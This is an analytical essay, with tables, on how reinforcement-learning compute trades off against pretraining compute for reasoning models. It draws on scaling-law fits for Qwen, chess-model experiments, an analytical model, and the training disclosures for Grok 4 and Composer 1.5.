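K is the efficiency a model approaches as its size grows, and N₀ is the size at which it reaches half of K. One fit to the Qwen base models gives K = 0.135 and N₀ = 13.1 billion parameters. The table shows what these values imply.

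| Model size | Learning efficiency | Cut in error rate from 10 times the RL compute | RL increase that would halve the error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 0.047 | 10% | 2.5 million-fold |
| 14B | 0.070 | 15% | 21,000-fold |
| 32B | 0.096 | 20% | 1,400-fold |
| 72B | 0.114 | 23% | 430-fold |

The last column extends the power law far beyond the data for the smaller models and shouldn't be read as a forecast, but it shows how much a modest difference in the exponent matters. Learning efficiency rises by nearly half from 7B to 14B, but by only about a fifth from 32B to 72B. At small compute budgets, the 32B model outperformed the 72B model because it could train for more steps with the same number of FLOP.

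Pretraining quality seems to matter as well as scale. For instruction-tuned models, the fitted coefficients imply that ten times as much RL cuts the error rate by about 21% for Qwen 72B and 16% for Llama 70B. The two models are almost the same size and received the same RL, so the difference must come from their architecture or from what they learned before RL.

A power law has no ceiling short of a perfect score, which looks incompatible with ScaleRL. The likely explanation is that Tan and colleagues trained for roughly 100 updates, whereas the longest ScaleRL run had 7,400, and an S-curve and a power law look alike over a short enough stretch. In an appendix, Tan and colleagues fit an S-curve to their own data and show that the learning efficiency can be interpreted as the curve's steepest slope.

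### A rough exchange rate from the Qwen models

Tan and colleagues don't calculate how much RL training a larger base model saves, but readers can calculate this from their 2025 results for models up to 14B parameters, each of which has its own fitted line.

The 1.5B model finished RL with a pass rate of 11.6%. The 14B model is about nine times as large, and its fitted line reaches 24% by 10¹⁸ FLOP, roughly the compute of its first update. Starting from the larger model therefore made the smaller model's entire RL run unnecessary, so the comparison can't give a ratio between RL and pretraining compute.

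The 7B and 14B models are close enough in performance to compare. The 7B base model reached 33.8% after about 7 × 10¹⁹ FLOP of RL, and the 14B base model's line passes that score at about 7 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, a tenth as much. Among the instruction-tuned versions, the 14B model needed about a twentieth of the compute to match the 7B model. Tan and colleagues count 6 FLOP per parameter per token and leave out the compute used to generate the attempts, but the omission hardly affects the ratios.

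If Qwen's developers trained both sizes on the same amount of text, the 14B model had twice the pretraining compute. Doubling pretraining compute would then be equivalent to increasing RL compute 10- to 20-fold, which is a slope ratio of 3.4 to 4.4. This estimate is close to Ord's ratio of 3 and doesn't use inference as an intermediate step.

I̶t would be a mistake to lean on this number.

With 500 test problems, the 7B base model's score is uncertain by about 2 points, and a change of that size would move the estimated saving from tenfold to between 7-fold and 16-fold. The straight lines also fit the 7B models only moderately well. The runs were short, used plain GRPO and limited answers to 4,096 tokens, so a stronger recipe might have taken the 7B model to the same score with much less compute.

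### Dividing a budget between attempts and updates

Even with the base model and the method settled, a developer can spend the same RL compute in different ways. *IsoCompute Playbook* divides the budget into three factors:

total attempts = problems per batch × attempts per problem × number of updates

The experiments behind it took about 120,000 GPU-hours and covered three base models of 4 to 8 billion parameters. With more attempts per problem, scores rose more slowly but kept rising for longer, so the best number of attempts grew with the compute budget before levelling off. On problems that the base model solved 30% to 60% of the time, the best number reached 512, and using up to 2,048 brought no further improvement.

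Harder problems favoured fewer attempts. When the base model almost never succeeds, many of the extra attempts go to problems on which every attempt fails, and these provide no signal. Making more updates on problems the model sometimes solved worked better. With 500 training problems instead of 6,000, the best number of attempts fell from 512 to 256, and more attempts than that led to overfitting.

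Overfitting is less of a worry with larger collections of problems. Tan and colleagues kept total training constant and found no significant drop in performance when the model saw each problem up to 25 times, but performance did drop at 100 times.

These results show that many comparisons between RL and pretraining are unfair to RL. A pretraining scaling curve usually joins the best results at each budget, with model size and amount of text chosen for that budget. An RL curve usually follows one run with fixed settings, which flattens earlier than a curve joining the best RL runs at each budget. Comparing the two makes RL appear to scale worse than it would for a developer who adjusted the settings at each budget, and so overstates the slope ratio.

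### Meta's curves for Muse Spark

The open experiments use models far smaller than the leading commercial ones, but Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026), the launch post for a commercial reasoning model, includes RL curves from the company's large-scale training. On the training problems, both pass@1 and pass@16 (the chance that at least one of 16 attempts succeeds) rose log-linearly with the number of RL steps. Accuracy also rose smoothly on held-out tasks.

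The increase in pass@16 suggests that RL did more than make the model find solutions more often that it could already find occasionally, at least on its training problems. The smooth curves also suggest that predictable RL gains aren't limited to small models and academic recipes.

They are of little use for estimating the value of a FLOP, however, because the horizontal axis counts steps. *Life After Llama*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that Meta didn't disclose the model's parameter count, architecture or training methods, so outsiders can't convert steps into compute. The conversion wouldn't be constant anyway. Meta penalised long reasoning during RL, and on some tests the model's reasoning grew longer, then much shorter, then longer again. A step in the middle of the run may have used much less compute than one before or after it.

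Meta does report pretraining efficiency in FLOP. It fitted a scaling law to a series of small models and estimates that its new methods reach the capabilities of its earlier model, Llama 4 Maverick, with less than a tenth of the compute. That result can't be combined with the RL curves to get an exchange rate, because the two use different units and different measures of performance. Meta presumably has the data to calculate one.

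### The missing pretraining slope

An RL curve from a single base model gives only b, the gain from a tenfold increase in RL compute. Calculating the slope ratio a/b also requires a, the gain from a tenfold increase in pretraining compute. Suppose b is 20 points at some stage of a run. The slope ratio is 1 if ten times as much pretraining would add 20 points to the score after RL, and 3 if it would add 60, but the RL curve is the same in both cases.

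b also shrinks as a run levels off. On ScaleRL's S-curve, if a stayed constant, a slope ratio (a/b) of 1 at the midpoint would rise to 25 by the time the run had made 99% of its total gain.

Comparing finished models of different sizes gives only a rough estimate. Scout and the 8B model differ in architecture as well as size, and the Qwen comparison relies on an assumption about how much text each model was trained on. A reliable estimate requires a set of base models that differ only in pretraining compute, each with its own RL curve. The ScaleRL team called scaling laws across pretraining compute, model size and RL data a natural next step, and other researchers have since built a joint law on ScaleRL's S-curve.

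## Experiments that vary pretraining and RL together

Pretraining many large language models and running RL on each would be prohibitively expensive. Shen and colleagues instead trained small chess models with 36 combinations of pretraining and RL, and fitted one law to all of them. By that law, when a developer divides the budget well between pretraining and RL, 10% more pretraining compute gives the same gain as 28% to 46% more RL compute.

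### Why chess makes the comparison affordable

A chess language model works like any other language model, except that its text consists of chess moves. Shen and colleagues write each move as four tokens: the piece, the square it leaves, the square it reaches, and a flag for events such as check. The vocabulary has 81 tokens, compared with about 100,000 for a typical English-language model. For pretraining, they collected 54 billion tokens of human games from the website Lichess, and the model learns to predict the next move in these games.

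Chess is narrow enough that a model with 20 million parameters can solve some puzzles, so a modest change in pretraining or RL produces a visible change in the score. A model of that size trained on web text would solve almost no competition maths problems, before or after RL. The largest chess pretraining runs used 6.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, or about 70 GPU-hours at 25% utilisation. Pretraining DeepSeek-V3, the base model for R1, took more than 40,000 times as much compute.

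Chess also makes the data easier to trust, because a program can check every move exactly. Shen and colleagues deleted every pretraining game that contained a position from their puzzles, so the models can't have memorised the answers.

The rest of the pipeline copies that of a reasoning model. After pretraining, each model gets the same supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which it learns to imitate worked examples for 33,000 puzzles. The reasoning in each example is a list of possible continuations, written in chess moves rather than words, followed by the line that a chess engine rates best. RL then uses GRPO on about 62,000 puzzles. An attempt scores 1 if every move matches the solution and 0 otherwise.

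Shen and colleagues pretrained models of ten sizes, from 5 million to 1 billion parameters, at 11 compute budgets. They ran RL on four of those sizes (20, 50, 200 and 680 million parameters), each at 8 to 11 levels of pretraining, for 1,000 to 5,000 steps.

In *EvoLM*, Qi, Nie and colleagues (2025) pretrained every model over its own token budget, lowering the learning rate to its minimum by the end. Saving copies from one long run and treating them as models with less pretraining would take less compute, but they found that such copies perform worse than models trained separately. They compared a 1-billion-parameter model trained on 40 billion tokens with a copy of another saved 40 billion tokens into a 160-billion-token run. After the same fine-tuning, the first solved 18% of the easiest problems in MATH within 16 attempts and the copy solved 9%. A study that relies on such copies therefore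 underestimates models with short pretraining and overestimates how much further pretraining would add.

### The joint law

Most of the chess RL runs stopped before their scores levelled off. Shen and colleagues therefore fitted each run with a straight line of pass@1 against the logarithm of RL compute, which approximates a short stretch of the S-curve that the ScaleRL team used. Each line has a height, measured at a reference amount of RL compute, and a slope. They then looked for properties of the base model that predict both, and arrived at

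score after RL = f(L) + g(N, T) × (log C_RL − log C_ref)

L is the pretraining loss on human games that the model hasn't seen, N is the number of parameters, T is the number of pretraining tokens and C_RL is RL compute. C_ref is the reference amount, 10²⁰ FLOP. The scores come from puzzles of intermediate difficulty because the stronger models approach their limit on easy ones, which flattens their slopes.

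The term f(L) is the score that a base model with loss L reaches after 10²⁰ FLOP of RL. Its fitted form is roughly

f(L) = 0.03 + 130 × e^(−12.9 L)

A model with a loss of 0.60 would reach about 9%, and one with a loss of 0.50 about 24%. The rank correlation between lower loss and higher score after RL rises from 0.93 at 10¹⁶ FLOP of RL to 0.99 at 10²⁰, so differences in pretraining still matter after a long RL run. Loss also predicts the score after RL better than the score just before it. An exponential curve in loss explains 98% of the variation among models at 10²⁰ FLOP of RL, but only 70% after SFT alone. Comparing models before RL would therefore give a noisier estimate of the value of pretraining.

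The slope, g(N, T), is the gain from each tenfold increase in RL compute. It rises with the logarithm of the number of pretraining tokens, with a correlation of 0.84, and more weakly with model size. When Shen and colleagues refitted the law, leaving out one model size each time, ten times as many tokens raised the slope by 1.6 to 1.9 percentage points, while ten times as many parameters raised it by 0.4 to 1.4 points.

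Because of g, the value of pretraining depends on how much RL will follow. At 10²⁰ FLOP of RL, the second term is zero and f alone gives the score. At 10¹⁸ FLOP, a base model trained on ten times as many tokens has an advantage about 3.4 points smaller than f implies, because its score rises more steeply with RL compute and it has had less RL. A developer who plans a long RL run therefore has more reason to pretrain on more tokens.

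### How accurate the law is

Shen and colleagues tested the law by leaving out one run at a time and predicting it from the others. Predictions based only on the model's size and token count had a typical error of 1.9 percentage points. With the measured pretraining loss, the error fell to 1.0 points. When they left out every run of one size, the errors were 1.3 to 1.7 points for the three smaller models and 4.8 points for the 680-million-parameter model, the only case where they had to extrapolate to a larger model. Any prediction for a 2-billion-parameter model probably has an error at least that large.

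The law predicts heights better than slopes. The correlation between predicted and actual values is 0.97 for heights and 0.89 for slopes, and it drops to 0.95 and 0.79 when a whole model size is left out. For more than half of the left-out runs, a flat line at the run's own average score fits better than the curve predicted from size and tokens. Shen and colleagues point out that many of the curves are nearly flat, so an error of two or three points looks bad by that measure. This is a fair defence of using the law to predict scores, but an exchange rate is a ratio of slopes, which the law predicts less well.

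The straight line also has no ceiling. Only the 20-million-parameter models had enough RL to show one. Their estimated ceilings ranged from 12% to 47% and were higher for models with lower pretraining loss. More pretraining therefore seems to raise the ceiling for RL as well as the speed of approaching it.

### The best split, and the slope ratio it implies

Shen and colleagues looked for the best split of a fixed budget in two ways. First, they picked the run with the highest measured score at each total budget. For the 20-million-parameter model, RL's share of compute in these runs rose from 5% at small budgets to 32% at large ones. At small budgets, starting RL early didn't make up for the weaker base model. At large budgets, a model this small gained little from pretraining on more human games, so RL was the better use of compute.

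They also combined the law with a Chinchilla-type formula, the standard kind for predicting pretraining loss from model size and tokens, to score combinations they hadn't trained. They tried about 400 splits at each of 260 budgets between 10¹⁷ and 10²¹ FLOP. The best model size grows with the budget. At the budgets where each larger model becomes the best choice, the best RL share rises from about 20% for the 50-million-parameter model to 28% for the 680-million-parameter one. This range is narrower than the 20-million-parameter model's, probably because developers who can choose the size can switch to a larger model before further pretraining of a small one stops being worthwhile.

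These shares imply a slope ratio, though Shen and colleagues don't calculate one. At the best split, k equals pretraining compute divided by RL compute, which gives the figures in the table.

| Case | RL share | Slope ratio k | Increase in RL that matches 10% more pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20M model, smallest budgets | 5% | 19 | 6-fold |
| 20M model, largest budgets | 32% | 2.1 | 22% |
| Fitted frontier, 50M model | 20% | 4 | 46% |
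| Fitted frontier, 680M model | 28% | 2.6 | 28% |

The first two rows are rough because they depend on which of about ten base models happened to perform best at each budget. The frontier figures of 4 and 2.6 are smoother. Ord's ratio of 3 falls between them, but both figures depend on several assumptions.

The calculation assumes that the law is right about the slopes and that "more pretraining" means more tokens for a model of the same size. It also treats SFT as part of pretraining, although the amount of SFT is fixed and can't be traded for RL. SFT takes as much compute as about 300 million pretraining tokens, which is trivial for the larger models but not for the small ones. If the 50-million-parameter model had 2 billion pretraining tokens at its frontier point, removing SFT would lower its slope ratio from 4 to about 3.5, and the fall along the frontier would be gentler than the table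 suggests.

Here too, a wide range of RL shares gives close to the best score. If k is 4 and a tenfold increase in RL compute adds 5 points, any RL share from 10% to 33% comes within half a point of the best score, a difference much smaller than the law's typical error. Shen and colleagues checked this by finding every split that the law predicts would score within 0.1 or 0.5 points of the best. The range of acceptable shares moved upwards as the budget grew, so their evidence that the RL share should rise with the budget is stronger than their evidence for any particular share.

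In the law, two effects lower k as pretraining grows. RL's slope gets steeper with more pretraining tokens, and further pretraining reduces the loss by less and less. The curvature of f raises k, because each further drop in loss raises the score by more than the one before, but this effect is evidently smaller over the range of the experiments. When RL starts from one fixed base model, k instead rises as the run levels off. The two trends are compatible because a developer on the frontier keeps improving the base model while adding RL.

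The shares are also measured in FLOP rather than GPU-hours. If each RL operation takes two to seven times as much GPU time as a pretraining operation, a company minimising GPU-hours with k at 4 would put 3% to 11% of its FLOP into RL instead of 20%. With k at 2.6, it would put in 5% to 16%.

Pretraining also scales differently in chess than in language, which is a further reason not to carry these numbers over. When the number of tokens grows tenfold, the part of the loss due to limited data shrinks nearly fivefold in chess, compared with about twofold in language by the standard estimate. The benefit of extra data therefore runs out sooner for chess models, which could make RL attractive at smaller budgets than it would be for a model of English. Shen and colleagues warn against treating their exponents as predictions for language models. Reasoning in chess doesn't depend on world knowledge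 or fluent writing, every puzzle has a single accepted solution, and none of the models has more than about a billion parameters.

### When one attempt isn't the measure

The figures so far are for pass@1. RL seems to help much less on pass@16. The 20-million-parameter model improved quickly at the start of RL and slowly afterwards, while the larger models' curves were almost flat and in some runs fell slightly. More pretraining often raised pass@16 by more than the same compute spent on RL. When b, the gain from more RL, is close to zero, the slope ratio a/b has no useful upper limit, so runs that give a ratio of about 3 on pass@1 can give a much larger one on pass@16.

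Shen and colleagues followed a 50-million-parameter model move by move and found several changes that partly cancel out. On easy puzzles, RL mostly made correct moves that the model already favoured more likely. On harder ones, it sometimes raised a correct move with under 5% probability into the model's top three, but it also reinforced wrong moves that the model already favoured. In one hard puzzle, the pretrained model gave about 95% of the probability to a wrong move. SFT spread the probability over many candidates, and RL then made the correct move the most likely, though another wrong move kept a substantial share.

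RL did more than sharpen this model, contrary to a popular view that it only makes likely answers likelier without adding new ones. If RL only sharpened, raising the pre-RL probabilities to some fixed power would reproduce the post-RL ones, but the best such power accounts for only about 17% of the change. RL changed the probabilities of both good and bad moves in a way that did little for pass@16.

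The supervised fine-tuning (SFT) that precedes RL may also hold pass@16 down. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) trained a 1-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens rich in maths and compared RL with and without SFT beforehand. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, RL after SFT raised pass@1 but lowered pass@32, while RL applied directly to the base model raised both. All the chess RL runs came after SFT, so their flat pass@16 curves might not be typical of RL alone.

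Bansal and colleagues also got RL to work surprisingly early. After only 4 billion tokens of pretraining, it raised pass@1 on GSM8K from about 2% to about 18%. The 18% excludes failed runs, since some runs from bases with 4 to 10 billion tokens didn't improve. This result is compatible with the chess finding that starting RL early is a mistake at small budgets, because Bansal and colleagues ran RL until it stopped helping and didn't compare it with using the same compute for more pretraining. Even a ninefold improvement can be a poor use of compute if more pretraining would have improved the model further.

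The value of RL also depends on how hard the target problems are. In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) compared RL with mid-training, which keeps the next-token objective but uses text close to the RL problems. They first trained a 100-million-parameter model on synthetic arithmetic word problems that took 2 to 10 operations to solve. They then divided a fixed amount of compute, by their own accounting, between mid-training and RL, both on problems that took 11 to 14 operations.

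On new problems of that length, the best pass@1 came from giving RL only 20% of the compute. On problems with 15 to 20 operations, which the base model almost never solved, giving RL 80% worked better. If these were optimal splits on smooth curves, the slope ratio between mid-training and RL would be about 4 in the first case and 0.25 in the second. Zhang and colleagues tried only five splits, so these ratios are very rough, but it is clear enough that mid-training helps more on problems like those in its text and RL helps more on problems that go beyond it.

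Sometimes no amount of RL can replace a small amount of pretraining on relevant data. In another of their experiments, half of the RL problems used an unfamiliar story setting. RL failed in that setting when the setting had made up 0.1% or less of the pretraining data, and succeeded when simple examples of it had made up 1%.

### The check on a mathematics model

Shen and colleagues repeated part of the experiment with ordinary text. They pretrained a 1-billion-parameter model, mostly on maths from the web, and prepared 14 versions trained on between 10 and 200 billion tokens. To avoid the problem with mid-run checkpoints, they trained each version for a further short stage in which the learning rate fell to zero. They then gave every version the same SFT and up to 3,000 steps of RL on maths problems.

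The pattern was the same as in chess. Versions with lower pretraining loss scored higher after RL, the relationship got tighter with more RL, and the RL slope rose almost linearly with the logarithm of the number of pretraining tokens. The split of compute between pretraining and RL varied widely. Based on the published settings, a full RL run used at most about 8% as much compute as pretraining for the version trained on 200 billion tokens, and up to one or two times as much for the one trained on 10 billion.

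This makes it less likely that the interaction between the stages is peculiar to chess. However, the experiment doesn't provide an exchange rate for language. It uses a single model size, so it can't separate the effect of size from that of tokens. Shen and colleagues call it a qualitative case study and don't work out the best split of compute between the stages.

Results from Bansal and colleagues suggest that the effect of tokens in the chess law may partly reflect the amount of task-relevant text. On MATH, a 4-billion-parameter model scored higher than a 1-billion one both before and after RL, but gained no more from RL. Adding 10 billion tokens of maths and reasoning text to the smaller model's pretraining considerably increased its gain from RL. In chess, all of the pretraining text is relevant to the puzzles, so adding tokens always adds relevant ones. Adding general web text to a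 maths model's pretraining probably won't produce the same steepening.

### Where more pretraining stops helping

Qi and colleagues tested that more directly. They trained over 100 models with 1 or 4 billion parameters in four stages: pretraining on general web text, continued pretraining on mostly maths text, SFT and RL. In each set of experiments, they varied one stage and held the rest fixed.

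The gains from general pretraining soon levelled off. On standard language tests, the 1-billion-parameter model improved from about 46% to 52% as its web text increased from 20 to 80 billion tokens, and by less than a point with another 80 billion. Maths scores after SFT and RL levelled off at about the same point, which Qi and colleagues put at 80 to 160 tokens per parameter.

The table shows how this changes the comparison with RL. The scores are the percentage of maths problems solved at the first attempt.

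| Model and web text | After SFT | After SFT and RL |
|---|---|---|
| 1B, 80 billion tokens | 12.1 | 18.0 |
| 1B, 320 billion tokens | 14.1 | 20.1 |
| 4B, 80 billion tokens | 11.3 | 15.7 |
| 4B, 160 billion tokens | 22.0 | 27.8 |

For the smaller model, RL added about 6 points, while quadrupling the web text added 2. RL also took something like 1% as much compute as the extra 240 billion tokens of web text. This estimate uses the typical RL run of eight passes over 100,000 problems, and assumes the model made one attempt of 1,000 tokens per problem in each pass. For the larger model, doubling the web text added almost 11 points and RL only 4 to 6.

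Both results can be true because the two models were at different points on their pretraining curves. At 80 billion tokens, the 1-billion-parameter model had seen 80 tokens per parameter and was already near its plateau, while the 4-billion-parameter model had seen only 20. The larger model's jump is suspiciously big, though. At 80 billion tokens it scored below a model a quarter of its size, so that result may have been unusually poor.

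Shen and colleagues argue that their law explains these plateaus, because when more text hardly lowers the loss, it can't raise the score after RL by much either. The law doesn't explain the declines that Qi and colleagues saw on some tasks outside maths once web text went past 160 billion tokens.

The benefit of general web text levelled off, but maths text still helped a great deal. With 160 billion tokens of web text and no maths stage, the smaller model solved 6% of a cleaned-up version of GSM8K after SFT. Another 50 billion tokens, of which 42 billion were maths, raised that to 21%. The maths stage also made RL more effective, as in the chess law. Without it, RL sometimes left the model worse than SFT alone, and the gain from RL tended to grow with the amount of maths text. An exchange rate that counts every pretraining token equally would therefore put RL far ahead of pretraining when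 the extra tokens are web text, but not when they are mostly maths.

Accuracy also stopped improving with more RL, after about 8 to 16 passes over the same 100,000 problems, or at about 150,000 to 200,000 problems with eight passes each. Pass@16 began to fall after only four passes. With 350,000 problems or more, the model's answers grew past the length limit and scores dropped sharply. These limits apply to one recipe, which used Proximal Policy Optimization, an older method than GRPO. The ScaleRL runs kept improving for far longer.

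Qi and colleagues also divided 100,000 problems between SFT and RL. Maths scores rose as SFT's share grew to about 70,000 problems, then levelled off. Because they fixed the number of problems and not the compute, the result is more informative about how to divide scarce data than about how to divide FLOP. It still shows that RL competes for resources with SFT as well as with pretraining. The chess experiments don't test the trade-off with SFT because they give every model the same SFT.

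### A mathematical model with a different answer

*An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (Patel, Confavreux and colleagues, 2026) replaces the language model with a simpler model that can be solved mostly on paper, and finds the best split of a fixed compute budget among pretraining, SFT and RL. Pretraining gets the largest share, as in chess, but the best RL share first rises with the budget and then falls.

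In their model, each example is a long list of random numbers in which some directions carry a useful signal and the others carry weaker noise. Pretraining trains a linear autoencoder, a network that learns to compress its input and reconstruct it. The autoencoder finds the directions with the strongest variation. With few examples it finds them imprecisely, and part of the signal is permanently lost because the later stages can't change what the autoencoder has learned.

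A second, very simple network then uses the compressed data to make a sequence of yes-or-no decisions. In SFT, it gets a label for every decision, but some of the labels are wrong. In RL, it gets a reward only if every decision in the sequence is right. If P is the chance that one decision is right and T is the number of decisions, the chance of a reward is

Pᵀ

With six decisions, a network that guesses at random earns a reward 1.6% of the time, while one that gets each decision right 90% of the time earns it 53% of the time. RL therefore makes almost no progress for a long time at first, though some SFT beforehand can shorten this period. Patel and colleagues saw the same effect when they trained a real 1-billion-parameter language model on GSM8K.

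In the model, pretraining gets so much compute mainly because only pretraining can lower the minimum error that SFT and RL can reach. With enough pretraining examples, that minimum is inversely proportional to the square root of their number, so halving it takes four times as many. Real RL updates the entire network, so the model overstates pretraining's effect on the final result. Pretraining's share of compute also depends on Patel and colleagues' assumption that it takes 1,000 updates, each on the full set of examples.

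The best RL share rises and then falls as the budget grows because the relative value of SFT changes. At small budgets, rewards are rare, so SFT's steady feedback is worth more even though some of it is wrong. As accuracy improves, rewards become common, and RL becomes more useful because its feedback is never wrong. At still larger budgets, SFT regains ground because, in this model, a longer SFT stage lets RL reach a lower final error as well as start faster. The best split also depends strongly on how many labels are wrong. SFT is the better use of compute when none are, and the split shifts towards RL as label errors increase.

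None of this can happen in the chess law, which holds SFT fixed and divides compute only between pretraining and RL. The law also treats the gain from RL as a straight line that never levels off, so saturation can't reduce RL's share at large budgets. In the simplified model, RL approaches a limit that only more pretraining or SFT compute can raise. The steady rise from 20% to 28% may therefore be only the early part of a longer curve, and Shen and colleagues didn't test budgets large enough to find out.

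How much the fall matters depends on whether longer SFT improves the final result of RL. Patel and colleagues show in their equations that it does, but their test on a language model shows only the faster start. Qi and colleagues found that more SFT kept improving maths scores up to about eight passes over the data, but also left less for RL to add. Patel and colleagues also leave out the cost of getting good labels. Including it would make SFT less attractive.

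Both approaches show the same kind of interaction between pretraining and RL. In the simplified model, with the compute for SFT and RL held fixed, better pretraining raises RL's share because a better starting point earns rewards more often. In chess, RL's slope rises with the number of pretraining tokens. Agreement between such different methods makes a constant slope ratio hard to defend.

### Mixing the stages

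All these comparisons assume that pretraining ends before RL begins. *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) relaxes that assumption. It uses a form of RL that trains the model to predict its own successful attempts, so the same update rule applies to those attempts and to ordinary text. A developer can mix the two kinds of data in any proportion at any point in training.

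The comparison between mixed and separate stages used models of 124 million parameters, trained on 20 billion tokens of text and on reasoning puzzles. The mixed runs added worked puzzle solutions to the last part of pretraining and kept using them during RL. Mixing gave the best pass@1 at the largest and very smallest total training compute budgets, while separate stages did best in between. On puzzles larger than any in training, mixing was better at almost every budget.

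Bansal and colleagues got a similar result by averaging the SFT and RL updates at each step. For every amount of pretraining they tested, this gave a higher pass@32 than running SFT and then RL.

The result therefore depends on the order of training as well as the total compute in each stage. A slope ratio measured with separate stages may understate what either kind of training can do when a developer combines them well. Song and colleagues compared particular mixtures on small models and didn't fit a scaling law, so we can't estimate the size of any understatement from their results.

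## Models whose RL cost as much as their pretraining

Commercial developers had already raised RL's share of compute far above the 1% or less used for the earliest reasoning models by the time Shen and colleagues measured the best split between pretraining and RL on small chess models. According to two forecasts from 2025, growth at that pace had to end soon because RL would reach the limit of the total training budget.

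### Why fast growth had to end

In May 2025, Josh You of Epoch AI expected RL compute to catch up with the largest training runs, perhaps within a year, and then to grow only as fast as total training compute, about fourfold a year. OpenAI had just increased RL compute tenfold between o1 and o3, released four months apart. Josh You used DeepSeek-R1's RL training, an estimated 6 × 10²³ FLOP, as a guide to the scale of RL at the time, and put the largest training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP. If RL compute grew tenfold every three to five months, it would close that gap in 7 to 11 months.

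DeepSeek's figures later showed that the estimate for DeepSeek-R1 was much too high. Starting from the more likely 8 × 10²¹ FLOP and growing at the same rate, RL compute would take 12 to 20 months to reach 10²⁶ FLOP, and somewhat longer to catch up with the largest runs if they kept growing. OpenAI may have been well ahead of DeepSeek, though, so the original date wasn't necessarily wrong.

Josh You added that progress in reasoning models might slow once RL reached the limit. The logarithmic model gives a rough estimate of how much. Suppose the slope ratio k is 3, pretraining compute grows fourfold a year, and RL compute grows tenfold every four months, or a thousandfold a year. The combined gain is then equivalent to a 40-fold increase in pretraining compute each year. Once RL compute also grows only fourfold a year, the combined gain is equivalent to about a sixfold increase. On the logarithmic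 scale, annual progress from compute falls by half.

Ord made the second forecast in November 2025. He estimated that companies had scaled RL up about a million-fold while no more than doubling their total training cost, and that a second million-fold increase would multiply the total cost by a million. He thought OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were close to using as much compute for RL as for pretraining. He wrote that another 10- or 100-fold increase in RL compute might bring one or two more jumps beyond GPT-5, and that this would be "the end of the line for cheap RL-scaling".

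Scaling up RL tenfold adds little to total training compute when RL is a small share of it, but adds a great deal once RL uses as much compute as pretraining. The table also shows how much compute it would take to get the same gain by scaling up pretraining instead, a comparison Ord doesn't make.

| RL compute relative to pretraining | Rise in total cost from 10 times the RL | Same gain from pretraining, k = 3 | Same gain from pretraining, k = 1 |
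|---|---|---|---|
| 1% to 10% | 1.09-fold | 2.1-fold | 9.9-fold |
| 10% to 100% | 1.8-fold | 2.0-fold | 9.2-fold |
| 100% to 1,000% | 5.5-fold | 1.6-fold | 5.5-fold |

With a slope ratio of 3, extra RL compute helps much more than extra pretraining compute in the first row, slightly more in the second and less in the third. With a slope ratio of 1, the two help equally in the third row. Once RL compute matches pretraining compute, no developer can still get large gains from relatively little RL compute, whatever the slope ratio. The slope ratio determines whether more RL is still worthwhile at that point.

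Ord's most striking estimate is an extreme case of the third row. xAI trained Grok 4 on 200,000 GPUs. To get one more GPT-sized jump from RL alone, Ord estimates, the company would have to replace each GPU with five data centres the size of the current one and use five years of the world's electricity. RL alone therefore looks hopeless as a route to such a jump, but a company that can afford ten times the compute doesn't have to scale RL alone and would divide the compute between pretraining and RL.

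### Grok 4

xAI was the first large developer to say publicly that it had reached the point Ord describes. In its launch post, xAI's *Grok 4* (2025), the company writes that it ran RL "at pretraining scale". A chart in the launch video, which Ord reproduces, has pretraining compute in white and RL compute in orange, and suggests that the two were about equal for Grok 4.

xAI gives no figure in FLOP or GPU-hours, so it is unclear which of the two was "about equal". An RL operation probably takes two to seven times as much GPU time as a pretraining operation. On that estimate, RL accounted for 12% to 33% of the combined FLOP if the two stages took equal GPU time, or 67% to 88% of the combined GPU time if they used equal FLOP.

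The statements about growth are also hard to reconcile. Palazzolo's *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning* reports that xAI said it used ten times as much RL compute for Grok 4 as for Grok 3. R&D World reports that at the launch, Elon Musk described an order of magnitude more training from Grok 2 to Grok 3 and another from Grok 3 to Grok 4. DeepLearning.AI's *Grok 4 Shows Impressive Smarts, Questionable Behavior* also reports that total processing power grew more than tenfold. But if pretraining stayed at 1 unit and RL grew tenfold to match it, the total rose from 1.1 units to 2, which is less than double. For the total to grow tenfold, xAI would have had to scale up pretraining tenfold as well, and its launch post doesn't mention such an increase. The tenfold figure is most likely for RL only.

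Even a firm tenfold figure wouldn't give a slope, because xAI also made its training six times as compute-efficient and extended the RL tasks from mostly maths and code to many more domains. xAI doesn't say where the sixfold gain came from. If it came from keeping the GPUs busier, ten times the RL operations took only 1.7 times the GPU-hours. If it came from learning more per operation, Grok 4's RL was equivalent to 60 times Grok 3's. xAI also gave Grok 4 tools such as web browsing, which raise scores without making each training FLOP more effective.

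So Grok 4 is good evidence that a company was willing to spend this much on RL, but we can learn little from it about what the company got in return.

### Composer 1.5 and twenty times more RL

In February 2026, Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in AI, released the coding model Composer 1.5. It was built on the same pretrained model as its predecessor, Composer 1, which makes comparing the two closer to an experiment. According to Plushcap's summary of Cursor's announcement, *Introducing Composer 1.5*, the company scaled RL 20 times further. The agency Digital Applied reports that post-training took more compute than the base model's pretraining had.

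Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) gives scores for both models, tested in the same way. It also gives scores for the next model and for Kimi K2.5, the open model from the Chinese company Moonshot on which Cursor built that next model. CursorBench consists of tasks from the coding sessions of Cursor's engineers. SWE-bench Multilingual consists mostly of isolated bug fixes, and Terminal-Bench covers work at a computer's command line.

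| Model | CursorBench | SWE-bench Multilingual | Terminal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Composer 1 | 38.0% | 56.9% | 40.0% |
| Composer 1.5 | 44.2% | 65.9% | 47.9% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 36.0% | 65.1% | 47.3% |
| Composer 2 | 61.3% | 73.7% | 61.7% |

A 20-fold increase is 1.3 factors of ten, so Composer 1.5 gained between 5 and 7 points per tenfold increase in RL, less than half the slope on OpenAI's o1 chart. The difference isn't surprising, because the o1 chart shows results on competition maths, which responds unusually well to RL.

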